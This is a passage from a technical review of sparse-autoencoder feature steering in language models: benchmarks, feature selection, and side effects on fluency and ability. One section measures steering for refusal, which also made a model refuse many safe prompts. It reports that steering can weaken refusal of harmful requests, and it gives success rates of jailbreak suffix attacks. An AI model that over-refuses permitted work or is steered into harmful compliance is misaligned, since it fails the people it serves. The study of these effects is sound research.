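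Choosing features that detect concepts better did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues also used the example texts to pick, for each concept, the feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Linear probes, trained only to detect the concept, scored 0.940 for detection and 0.098 for steering.

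Wu and colleagues note that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts, which probably explains some of the poor result. The benchmark also provides little evidence about whether curved representations cause the failures, because it tests whether a concept is present, not whether a feature can move a quantity such as an age or a date from one value to another.

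### Features that detect and features that act

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) starts from the gap between detection and steering. It distinguishes input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly change what the model writes next. To tell them apart, it uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step directly to an internal vector. For a decoder direction, the logit lens gives the tokens that the direction would favour if nothing later in the model altered it. The paper calls the top 20 tokens $\ell$.

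The input score compares these tokens with the tokens that activate the feature. If $T$ is the set of tokens on which the feature fires most strongly, then

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap \ell|}{|T|}$$

The output score requires an experiment. The researchers give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and add the feature at ten times the strongest feature activation on that text. They then find the token in $\ell$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, and compute

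$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

The vocabulary is so large that the rank of any likely token hardly affects the score. An output score of 0.8 therefore means that steering gives one of the feature's favoured tokens a probability of about 80%.

Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Few features scored high on both. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low.

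A layer 8 feature in the 2B model that fires on the word "primary" illustrates the difference. Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Strengthening it never produced text about anything primary. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature for hair has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength the model wrote about a girl with messy hair. Even features with high scores on both measures can steer the model toward the wrong topic. One whose top token is "contact" made the model write about "lenses", a word that usually follows "contact".

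The researchers removed features with low output scores and counted how many of the 20 favoured tokens appeared in short steered texts. With the strictest threshold, the average rose from about 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4. Removing random features made no difference. This test is somewhat circular, because the output score measures whether steering promotes the same tokens. AxBench is a more independent check, because its judge checks the text for the concept described in the feature's label.

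On AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain because they compare their filtered scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 in the original AxBench paper, which are much lower than their own unfiltered scores.

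They suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge caused the higher starting point. Averaging each rating over the five test instructions before taking the harmonic mean probably contributed too, because it can hide zeros. Suppose half the responses only mention the concept and the other half only answer the instruction, all in perfect English. The average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2, although every response scores 0. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their finding that filtered features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31, by 0.470 to 0.401, therefore compares numbers from two different procedures.

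Filtering also limits the average to concepts whose feature passed, and somebody who wants one of the other concepts gets no feature. A threshold of 0.01, ten times lower than the one above, already removed about 60% of the features in the sample from all layers. The output score is still useful because it takes about six seconds per feature to compute and can show in advance that a feature is unlikely to work.

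### Relabelling features with Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen blame the labels more than the features. They replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions with tags that people had attached to posts on eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, on subjects from cooking to physics. They used dictionaries with about 131,000 features for layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B.

For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature fires. If the share exceeds a threshold, the feature counts as predicting the tag. They then scored each pair of feature and tag with a version of the F1 score, which balances missed posts against false alarms:

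$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count the correct predictions, false alarms and misses, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. The weight $w$ adjusts the feature's score to what it would be if only a share $\pi_0$ of posts had the tag, which makes rare and common tags comparable. With $\pi_0$ set to 0.001, one false alarm counts as much as 53 misses for a tag on 5% of posts. This strongly favours features that fire on little besides the tagged subject.

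They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs. Then they clamped each feature at a range of values, generated 20 responses at each, and chose the best value by cross-validation. With tags from several forums, the average score was close to the LoRA result from AxBench but below prompting. On the concept rating alone, the features nearly matched prompting. A control with 100 random features and their Neuronpedia labels largely reproduced the original low scores, so a more lenient test does not explain the improvement.

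According to the paper, another difference is that its method tunes the strength for each feature, while AxBench applied one value to all features. But according to Wu and colleagues, AxBench also chose the strength separately for every concept. The improvement must therefore come mainly from the choice of features and labels, along with the use of more responses for tuning.

That choice limits what the result can establish. Jørgensen and Hansen searched a large dictionary for the 50 feature–tag pairs that matched best and tested only those. AxBench starts with a concept and uses whatever feature carries that label. Someone who wants a model to write about baseball needs to know how likely the dictionary is to contain a good baseball feature, and testing only the best pairs doesn't measure that. One way to measure it would be to fix a list of tags in advance, test the best available feature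 for each, and count every failure.

In one of their ablations, the features their procedure chose steered better than random ones even with the old Neuronpedia labels, which suggests that selection matters apart from the new labels. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, perhaps because the strict matching had already found features with a clear effect.

The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's original concepts and LoRA might do better on the Stack Exchange tags too. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, probably because the tags are simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that easier labels cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap between features and prompting on the concept rating also shrank. That seems right, but the smaller gap is stronger evidence that the features match their new labels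 than that they rival fine-tuning.

AxBench has a selection effect of its own that favours autoencoders. All its concepts come from the labels of existing features, so the dictionary always contains at least one candidate feature for each concept, but it may contain none for a concept that a user brings from elsewhere. Together, the two studies suggest that a feature can steer fairly well if it matches the concept well, and that most features with a plausible label do not. The positive result may not carry over to other models, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the Llama Scope dictionaries. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful for research than in products.

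### Autoencoders with random parts

If steering works because training finds directions the language model itself uses, an autoencoder with random directions should steer much worse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing ordinary autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder was frozen at random values. In a third version, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

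Korznikov and colleagues measured editing with RAVEL, a benchmark built on facts about places, people and other things. For example, copying some feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. The score averages how well edits change the target fact and how well they preserve the others. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72 and soft-frozen ones 0.73. Automatically generated labels were also almost as accurate for soft-frozen features (0.88) as for ordinary ones (0.90). They conclude that such scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, though they do not reject sparse autoencoders in general.

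The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point $w$ can still turn towards a perpendicular direction $t$ that training finds useful:

$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,t$$

Its cosine with $t$ is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The paper calculates that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given concept's direction. But a cosine of 0.6 may well be enough for editing, and the paper's results at tighter constraints fit this explanation.

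| Decoder directions | Largest cosine with a perpendicular direction | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained freely | 1 | 85% | 0.720 |
| Cosine of at least 0.80 with random start | 0.60 | 79% | 0.728 |
| Cosine of at least 0.90 | 0.44 | 73% | 0.712 |
| Cosine of at least 0.95 | 0.31 | 69% | 0.681 |
| Frozen at random | 0 | 43% | 0.562 |

An edit that changed nothing would presumably get an editing score of about 0.5, because it would fail to change the target fact but preserve the others. Relative to that baseline, fully random directions have less than a third of the effect of trained ones. In layer 19 of the same model and in layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, even ordinary autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the similar scores of the random versions there are not very informative.

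RAVEL also differs from steering with one feature. The experimenters train a mask that selects which of the 73,728 features to copy, and a trained selection from so many directions can approximate an edit that no single direction provides. The control therefore gives good reason to distrust an editing score without a random baseline, but it does not show that a random feature would do as well as a trained one on AxBench. Running AxBench with features from a frozen decoder would test that directly.

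Korznikov and colleagues also consider the objection that features may be meaningful only in groups, as one would expect if many features share a manifold. They reply that people label and steer features individually, so a dictionary whose features are meaningful only in groups would be poorly suited to its main uses. They partially tested the objection by training classifiers on the five features most predictive of each concept. The best random version trailed the ordinary autoencoder by 3% to 8%. This is some evidence against the objection, but five features that help classify news topics may not together span a curve. Repeating the manifold reconstructions of Bhalla and colleagues with frozen dictionaries would test the objection more directly.

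### Training and choosing features for steering

The usual training goals, reconstruction and sparsity, do not account for a feature's effect on the output. Several studies from 2026 try to improve steering by changing how the autoencoder is trained or how features are selected.

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to TopK autoencoders for layer 3 of Pythia 70M, a very small language model. With the penalty, 1,699 of the 16,384 features remained active, and the share of active features that reappeared in other training runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. They then steered with a random sample of features, at a fixed strength and on three prompts each. A language model judged whether the output had moved closer to the feature's label, and the success rate rose from 6.3% without the penalty to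 13.0% with it.

The size of the improvement depends on how one counts features without usable labels. All 300 sampled features of the ordinary autoencoder had a usable label, but only 185 of the 300 from the penalised one did, and the researchers steered only those. If the other 115 count as failures, the penalised autoencoder's success rate is 8.0%, hardly better than the ordinary one's 6.3%. Jedryszek and Crook also suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary autoencoder of that size for comparison. The rank correlation between how well a label predicts a feature's activations and how well the feature steers rose, but only to 0.14.

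Fixed strengths are another problem because the same value can steer weakly with one dictionary and strongly with another. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) adjust each method's strength until the model's next-token probabilities have shifted by the same amount, as measured by KL divergence. They then check how much of the intended change each method has achieved.

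Their own method trains the features at each layer to predict which features will be active at the next, working backwards from the model's output. This is meant to favour features that later layers use. To steer, they average the feature activations on positive and on negative examples and add the difference between the two averages at every layer, so each intervention changes many features at once. They tested sentiment and truthfulness on eight models of up to about 2 billion parameters, and their method came first in 15 of 16 comparisons with seven other ways of learning sparse features. In GPT-2 Medium, it shifted the probability of positive sentiment by 0.186, compared with 0.139 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 0.171 for one trained to preserve the model's output.

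An equal shift makes for a fairer comparison than an equal coefficient, but it leaves out the damage the method does by replacing the activation at every layer with a reconstruction, without adding back what the reconstruction misses. Kaneko and colleagues use this altered model as the baseline for measuring steering and report the damage separately. The truthfulness results also call for some caution, because the steering vector came from true and false answers to other questions in the same multiple-choice test and may reflect how that test words its correct answers.

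Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, leaves the autoencoder unchanged and selects a combination of features by how often they fire. If feature $i$ fires on a share $p_A$ of tokens in one set of texts and $p_B$ in another, a single observation of whether it fires gives this much information about which set the text came from:

$$j_i = H\!\left(\frac{p_A+p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_A)+H(p_B)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

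The quantity is 0 if the two rates are equal and largest if the feature always fires in one set and never in the other. Its sum over all features measures how distinguishable the two sets are. Morise's algorithm builds a steering vector one feature at a time, aiming to make the model's ordinary firing rates as hard as possible to distinguish from those of the target texts. Because decoder directions overlap, strengthening one feature also changes how often others fire. The algorithm estimates these changes by passing the steering vector back through the encoder. It also rejects features that would move the rates too far from those of general text.

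The main experiment steered a model to ask one of seven kinds of question about a debate topic, such as a question about causes, evidence or alternatives. Steering with 100 features at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B produced the intended kind an average of 95% of the time, compared with 88% for an earlier method of choosing features and 82% for prompting. Most of prompting's failures were on questions about scope, where it succeeded only 26% of the time. For each kind, Morise reports the best result among those with fluent text, after trying 17 strengths and two settings of the algorithm. Prompting did not have this advantage.

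Choosing features by their labels may also miss some that are important for good steering. In a safety experiment by Morise, only four of the ten most influential features for steering a model towards harmless answers fired on text about safety or on explicit agreement and refusal. The other six fired on phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Good steering also seems to depend on using many features, since both Kaneko and colleagues and Morise report their best results with combinations. That fits the view that models spread many concepts over groups of features, but it is weak evidence for manifolds in particular, because combining almost any useful directions could help.

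### What an automated judge can miss

Most of these results depend on ratings by a language model judge, and under AxBench's formula a single mistaken rating of 0 makes a response's overall score 0. Jørgensen and Hansen found several doubtful ratings. In one case, a model steered with a feature for ornithology began a biography of Walt Disney by describing him as a plain little bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge rated the concept 0. A concept rating of 2 would have made the overall score 1.2.

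Some scores of 0 are harder to explain. Steering with a feature labeled "training" filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", the growth of muscle from exercise. The judge detected no trace of training and scored the output 0, but the feature may represent muscle growth, in which case the label is too broad. A score of 0 can mean that the feature has no effect, that its label is wrong, or that the judge missed the connection.

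Judges can also give scores that are too high. In the prompts that Arad and colleagues used, the instruction rating depends only on whether the response is on the right topic, so a false or uninformative answer can receive full marks. When Jørgensen and Hansen asked for names for a video channel about applying to graduate school, a model steered with a dinosaur feature suggested names for a channel about dinosaurs. The judge gave the response 2 out of 2 for following the instruction. AxBench also limits responses to 128 tokens, so it can't detect problems that appear only later in a text.

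In a small trial, Danish students rated some aspects more highly than the automated judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge's ratings were biased towards any steering method. The trial was too small to rule this out. AxBench also uses the judge's ratings to choose the steering strength for each concept, so any bias in the ratings can affect both the text and its score. This choice matters because every method in AxBench became worse at following instructions as the strength increased.

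## Side effects of steering on fluency, ability and unrelated behaviour

A steered model can bring up the chosen concept and still write worse sentences, get more questions wrong or change its answers on other subjects. If someone clamps feature $i$ to a value $c$ without adding back the error term $e$, the activation changes by

$$x' - x = (c - f_i(x))\,d_i - e$$

If $d_i$ has length 1, the factor $c - f_i(x)$ is the size of the change and $d_i$ is its direction. The size, the direction and the loss of $e$ can each cause side effects. Adding $e$ back prevents that loss, but separating the effects of size and direction requires a more careful experiment.

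### Fluency

The usual automatic measure of fluency is perplexity. A separate language model reads the steered text and assigns a probability $p_t$ to each of its $T$ tokens, and the perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big)$$

A perplexity of 30 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Repetitive text can have low perplexity because it is easy to predict, so researchers also count repeated word sequences.

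Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, measured perplexity and repetition while steering Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to write less toxic text or to express fear or sadness. For each goal, they took the ten features whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the quality, added up their decoder directions and scaled the sum to length 1. As they raised the steering strength, the effect grew and then levelled off. Perplexity stayed nearly flat at first, then rose sharply together with repetition. They chose strengths just below this rise, which were 30 to 35 for Gemma and 2 to 2.5 for Llama. The steering directions had the same length in both models, so the difference presumably reflects the typical size of each model's activations.

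Steered text can score well on the intended effect even when its fluency is damaged. In one example, steering with the fear direction turned a neutral opening into a story about a bear attack that ended "But I don still coming back into the forest every day." An emotion classifier still gave the text a 98% probability of expressing fear.

Stronger steering can also make a model stray from its task. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) describes asking Claude 3 Sonnet to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offered several completions, using both "he" and "she". With a feature for awareness of gender bias at strength 5, it gave one completion and a comment on the history of nursing. At strength 12, it wrote about women in elementary teaching instead of the nurse and ended with a grammatical error. In the AxBench ratings,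 instruction-following also worsened as strength increased.

### The validity-decay model

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, try to explain why steering works at low strengths and fails at high ones. For each query, they write one answer that shows the target quality, $A_p$, and one that shows its opposite, $A_n$. They then measure two quantities from the probabilities that the model gives to these answers:

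$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P(A_p)}{P(A_n)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P(A_p)+P(A_n)}{1-P(A_p)-P(A_n)}$$

Given one positive and one negative restaurant review, preference measures whether the model favours the positive one, and utility measures how likely it is to write either. Utility is only a rough measure of competence, because a model that tended to write a different but equally good review would score lower.

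Their main assumption is that activations for text the model handles well lie on or near a set of few dimensions, and that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it lies from this set. They call this reliability validity. Steering moves the activation along a straight line, so at a positive strength $m$ they model the average validity as

$$D(m) = \left(1+\frac{(m-m_+)^2}{L_+}\right)^{-p_+}$$

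Here $m_+$ is the strength at which the line meets the set, $L_+$ determines how far the activation can go before validity drops noticeably, and $p_+$ determines how steep the drop is. Negative strengths have their own three constants. Utility depends on the strength only through validity, while preference also has a term that grows with the strength:

$$\text{utility} = \beta_u D(m) + b_u, \qquad \text{preference} = (\alpha m + \beta_p)\,D(m) + b_p$$

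For example, let $m_+ = 0$, $L_+ = 100$, $p_+ = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, ignoring the other constants in the preference formula. Validity falls from 1 to 0.5 at strength 10 and to 0.1 at strength 30. The gain in preference, $m\,D(m)$, peaks at 5 at strength 10 and falls to 3 at strength 30. Strengths above 10 would therefore reduce both utility and the intended effect. With $p_+ = 1/2$, the gain would level off instead of falling, which is closer to the curves Xu and colleagues usually observed.

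They fitted these formulas to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions about psychopathic traits, a power-seeking dataset and ten AxBench concepts. They tested steering vectors, LoRA and direct changes to the weights, but not sparse autoencoder features. The fits were very close. For each model and method, the average $R^2$ over the three datasets was 0.94 to 0.99 for preference and 0.98 to 0.99 for utility.

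The utility formula has eight adjustable constants and the preference formula has nine, which is enough to fit many smooth curves. Xu and colleagues estimated these constants from the model's outputs, without measuring how far the activations had moved from natural ones. The fits are good evidence that the side effects of steering follow a regular pattern, but weak evidence that moving activations off a manifold causes them. A stronger test would measure that distance directly and check whether it predicts the loss of utility better than steering strength does.

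### Ability and refusal

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested whether a feature could make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse dangerous requests more reliably. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 24,576 features on layer 6 and recorded the 52 features that fired while the model refused one such request. They clamped each one to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts. Feature 22373 increased refusals the most, so they used it for the main experiments, at strengths of 10 and 12.

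The refusal rates below come from Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, some written to trick a model into complying. The other three columns give accuracy on exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

| Intervention | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
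| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1% | 19.5% | 57.5% | 55.2% | 76.9% |

The feature clearly works, but at strength 12 the model also refused two-thirds of the safe prompts and lost more than half its accuracy in mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so refusals did not cause the lower scores. On MMLU, the steered model lost accuracy even in subjects unrelated to safety, such as mathematics, and chose option C far too often.

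A written instruction barely lowered scores on the ability tests. It also did slightly better than the feature in long conversations in which another model gradually sought harmful help. These attempts succeeded 56% of the time without intervention, 33% with the feature at 12 and 29% with the instruction. But the instruction led the model to refuse more of the safe prompts in XSTest that merely sound dangerous, 55% compared with 46% for the feature at 12.

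The losses do not seem specific to refusal. O'Brien and colleagues also amplified a feature for Western philosophy in the same autoencoder, which could reduce accuracy even more than amplifying the refusal feature. One wrong answer was that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

Ability can collapse suddenly as steering gets stronger. In experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, raising one refusal feature from 2.5 to 3 increased refusals of unsafe prompts only from 80% to 82%, but reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 61% to 7%. MMLU accuracy fell much less, from 59% to 53%. GSM8K requires a written solution of several steps, so small errors at each token may add up. With another refusal feature at 4, accuracy on the multiple-choice TruthfulQA test fell to 0.18%. This is far below what guessing would score, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers. A low benchmark score can therefore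 reflect lost fluency as well as lost knowledge.

### Unrelated behaviour

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) appears to be the first systematic test of how steering affects unrelated behaviour. The researchers selected 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, mostly concerned with social bias and political views, and varied the steering strength from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, steering had little effect on accuracy on MMLU or on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions. Outside this range, accuracy fell sharply. The range was about the same for all 29 features, which suggests that much of this loss came from the strength of the steering rather than from the particular feature.

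Within the safe range, steering the features still changed answers in ways their labels did not suggest. The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a benchmark that covers nine kinds of social bias. When they raised the feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5, the gender bias score increased by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A text that discusses bias may be criticising or expressing it, so the label is not enough to predict which way the bias score will move.

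Political questions gave a similar result. Steering with a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A feature about immigrants taking jobs increased anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points.

Steering may not be the cause of the link between abortion and immigration. Durmus reports that prompts describing a person's views on abortion also changed the model's answers on immigration. With a generally anti-abortion prompt, 51% of the answers were anti-immigration, compared with 16% for a generally pro-abortion-rights prompt. Opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often go together in public debate, so the model has probably learned to associate them. Steering with a more precise direction might therefore have much the same effect.

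Some side effects were beneficial. Steering with a feature for presenting multiple perspectives reduced all nine bias scores without lowering accuracy on the benchmark. But Anthropic reports no comparison with random directions, so it is hard to tell how much steering by the same amount in any direction would have changed the scores. The researchers also estimated each probability from only ten sampled answers, which makes small changes unreliable.

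*STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, broader study by Ong and colleagues that mapped the effects of steering across 67 behaviours in three models. *STR* also reviews other work which found that steering for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests.

### Attempts to reduce the costs

One approach is to keep the steered activation close to its usual range. Eshraghi and colleagues rescale it to its original length and limit how far it can extend along the steering direction. They also penalise repeated tokens when the model chooses its next word. With all three changes, perplexity on Gemma 2 2B fell from about 82 to 30, and repetition fell by about two-thirds. Rescaling and limiting the activation can both weaken the push, which undermines their argument that the intended effect is unchanged because the steering signal is the same. The penalty also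 directly reduces repetition, which is one of the measures of success. More elaborate corrections use a diffusion model to move the activation back towards natural ones.

The main proposal of Eshraghi and colleagues, published in July 2026, is to steer only some tokens. At each token, the program steers with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the activation alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity, and steering 70% kept over three-quarters of the increase in fear and sadness. Results for Gemma 2 2B were more uneven:

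| Probability of steering each token | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering nine-tenths of the tokens instead of half barely changed the effect on toxicity but more than doubled the effect on fear. Toxicity cannot fall below zero, so full steering may be stronger than that task needs. Perplexity and repetition, which were reported for toxicity on Gemma, fell as fewer tokens were steered. However, the steering strength was fixed in these comparisons, and the best strength rose when fewer tokens were steered. It is therefore unclear whether skipping tokens is better than steering every token more gently.

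Another option is to steer only on unsafe prompts, which O'Brien and colleagues detected with a classifier. This avoided most of the loss of ability and still raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 28 points, compared with 38 points for constant steering. The model presumably still loses ability whenever steering is on, and the method depends on the classifier detecting unsafe prompts. They also tried multiplying the refusal feature's activation instead of clamping it, so that steering would be strongest where the feature was already active. MMLU accuracy still dropped sharply once the factor exceeded 500.

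Gentle steering with two features worked better against one type of automated attack, which adds a computer-generated string to a harmful request. Clamping features 22373 and 20528 to 4 cut the attack's success rate from 54% to 13%. MMLU accuracy fell by only three points, and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. But the attack strings were optimised against the unsteered model, and an attacker who could optimise against the steered one might do better.

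Xu and colleagues train steering vectors with SPLIT, a method that rewards a preference for the target answer, up to a set margin, while keeping both answers likely. On the AxBench concepts with Gemma 2 9B, these vectors had an overall score of 1.65 out of 2, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier training method and 1.06 for difference-in-means. But when the researchers used SPLIT to train LoRA or direct weight changes on Gemma, the overall score was slightly below that of the best earlier method.

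Supervised Transcoder Replacement, which Yu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, changes the model itself. It replaces one MLP with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Yu and colleagues train the transcoder to strengthen the target behaviour under steering, to make the steered model answer harmful requests as the original unsteered model does, and to change little when steering is off. They then freeze the transcoder and fit a new steering vector inside it.

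The target behaviour was a stated willingness to accept correction. In the table, "target" is the average probability of the answer that expresses this willingness, and "harmful" is the rate of compliance with harmful requests from three datasets not used in training. The steering vectors in the table were trained only to increase the target probability.

| Condition | Gemma 3 4B: target | harmful | Llama 3.1 8B: target | harmful | Gemma 3 12B: target | harmful |
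|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unsteered | 77.1% | 11.4% | 76.7% | 17.2% | 73.2% | 10.9% |
| Original, steered | 79.7% | 42.5% | 74.1% | 20.4% | 82.0% | 35.0% |
| Replacement, unsteered | 78.5% | 10.9% | 79.3% | 16.3% | 78.2% | 11.1% |
| Replacement, steered | 79.6% | 14.4% | 84.7% | 15.4% | 84.1% | 12.9% |

The replacement removed most of the side effect on both Gemma models. Steering had increased harmful compliance by 31 points in Gemma 3 4B and 24 in the 12B model, and with the replacement these increases fell to under 4 and about 2. However, the replacement produces part of the target behaviour even without steering, and steering then adds less to it. The gain from steering fell from 2.6 points to 1.1 in the 4B model and from 8.9 to 5.9 in the 12B model. Some of the protection may therefore come from a weaker response to steering, but this cannot explain all of it, because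 the increase in harmful compliance shrank much more than the gain in the target behaviour.

Yu and colleagues also tested OPIUM, which already includes protection when it fits the steering vector. With OPIUM, the replacement reduced harmful compliance from 38.9% to 13.8% on Gemma 3 4B, but made no clear difference on Llama, where OPIUM alone had kept harmful compliance near the unsteered level. Replacement training needs examples of the behaviour to protect, and these results concern safety, so they give little indication of whether it would also preserve fluency or mathematical ability.

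### Separating size, direction and reconstruction

The studies differ in how well they can identify the source of the damage.

| Study | Size of the push | Direction | Imperfect reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | varies the strength | compares 29 features, but no random directions | avoids it by adding the direction |
| O'Brien and colleagues | varies the strength | compares features at the same strength | adds the error back and tests the reconstruction alone |
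| Xu and colleagues | varies the strength | compares several training methods | does not arise |
| Eshraghi and colleagues | varies the strength and the share of tokens | uses one direction per goal | avoids it by adding the direction |
| Yu and colleagues | sets the same nominal size | compares three fitting methods | tests the replacement without steering |

O'Brien and colleagues give the clearest evidence on how reconstruction alone affects ability. When they passed on the autoencoder's output without steering, MMLU accuracy fell from 68.8% to 66.5%, while TruthfulQA rose from 65.0% to 66.3% and GSM8K from 82.5% to 85.7%. Imperfect reconstruction therefore cannot explain the large losses under steering. They chose layer 6 because its autoencoder had by far the lowest error of those they trained, so reconstruction could reduce accuracy more at other layers or when applied at many layers.

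Clamping either of the two refusal features to 12 pushes the model by about the same amount, because all decoder directions in this autoencoder have length 1. Feature 22373 reduced GSM8K accuracy to 36%, while feature 20528 left it at 77%. The direction clearly matters, but feature 20528 also caused fewer refusals of unsafe prompts. At strength 10, feature 22373 still caused more of these refusals than feature 20528 did at 12. MMLU accuracy was about the same in these two settings, and GSM8K accuracy with feature 22373 was 70%. Much of the apparent difference between the directions therefore disappears when their intended effects are closer, although feature 22373 still caused twice as many refusals of safe prompts.

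A fairer test compares directions that have equally large effects on the output. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) does this in Llama 3.1 8B for two groups of 25 features, which a statistical model had predicted to be clean or messy. Both groups changed the model's output scores by almost the same amount, 12.82 and 12.85 on average. Duan then counted how many features at a later layer had changed noticeably and divided this count by the size of the effect. The clean group averaged 0.209 and the messy group 0.281, so the clean group disturbed about a quarter fewer later features for the same overall effect. In Gemma 2 2B the difference was only 4%, and the effects were not as evenly matched. These counts concern features inside the model, and a direction that disturbs fewer of them does not necessarily produce more fluent text or more correct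 answers.

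## Whether a feature's effect is stable and predictable

A direction that disturbs few other features on average could still affect the output differently from one text to the next, and averages over many prompts would hide this. Several studies from 2026 instead follow one feature across many contexts or strengths, and some try to predict its effect before steering with it.

### Removing one feature in many contexts

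Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, introduced a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They applied it to three autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features. For each feature, the procedure is:

1. Collect up to 64 texts on which the feature is active.
2. Replace the activation at the chosen token with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and record the logits. These are the scores the model gives every possible next token before turning them into probabilities.
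3. Set the feature to zero, decode again, and record the new logits.
4. Subtract the original logits from the new ones to get the effect of removing the feature in that text.
5. Repeat this for every text and classify the resulting cloud of effects by its shape.

Both runs use the reconstruction, so reconstruction error cannot explain the difference between them. Removing a feature always moves the activation along the same line, its decoder direction. If the logits change in different directions in different texts, the rest of the model must be processing the edit differently.

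To measure how well the effects agree, the researchers scale each one to length 1, which gives directions $v_1,\dots,v_n$, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$C_{\text{ray}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k} v_i\cdot v_k$$

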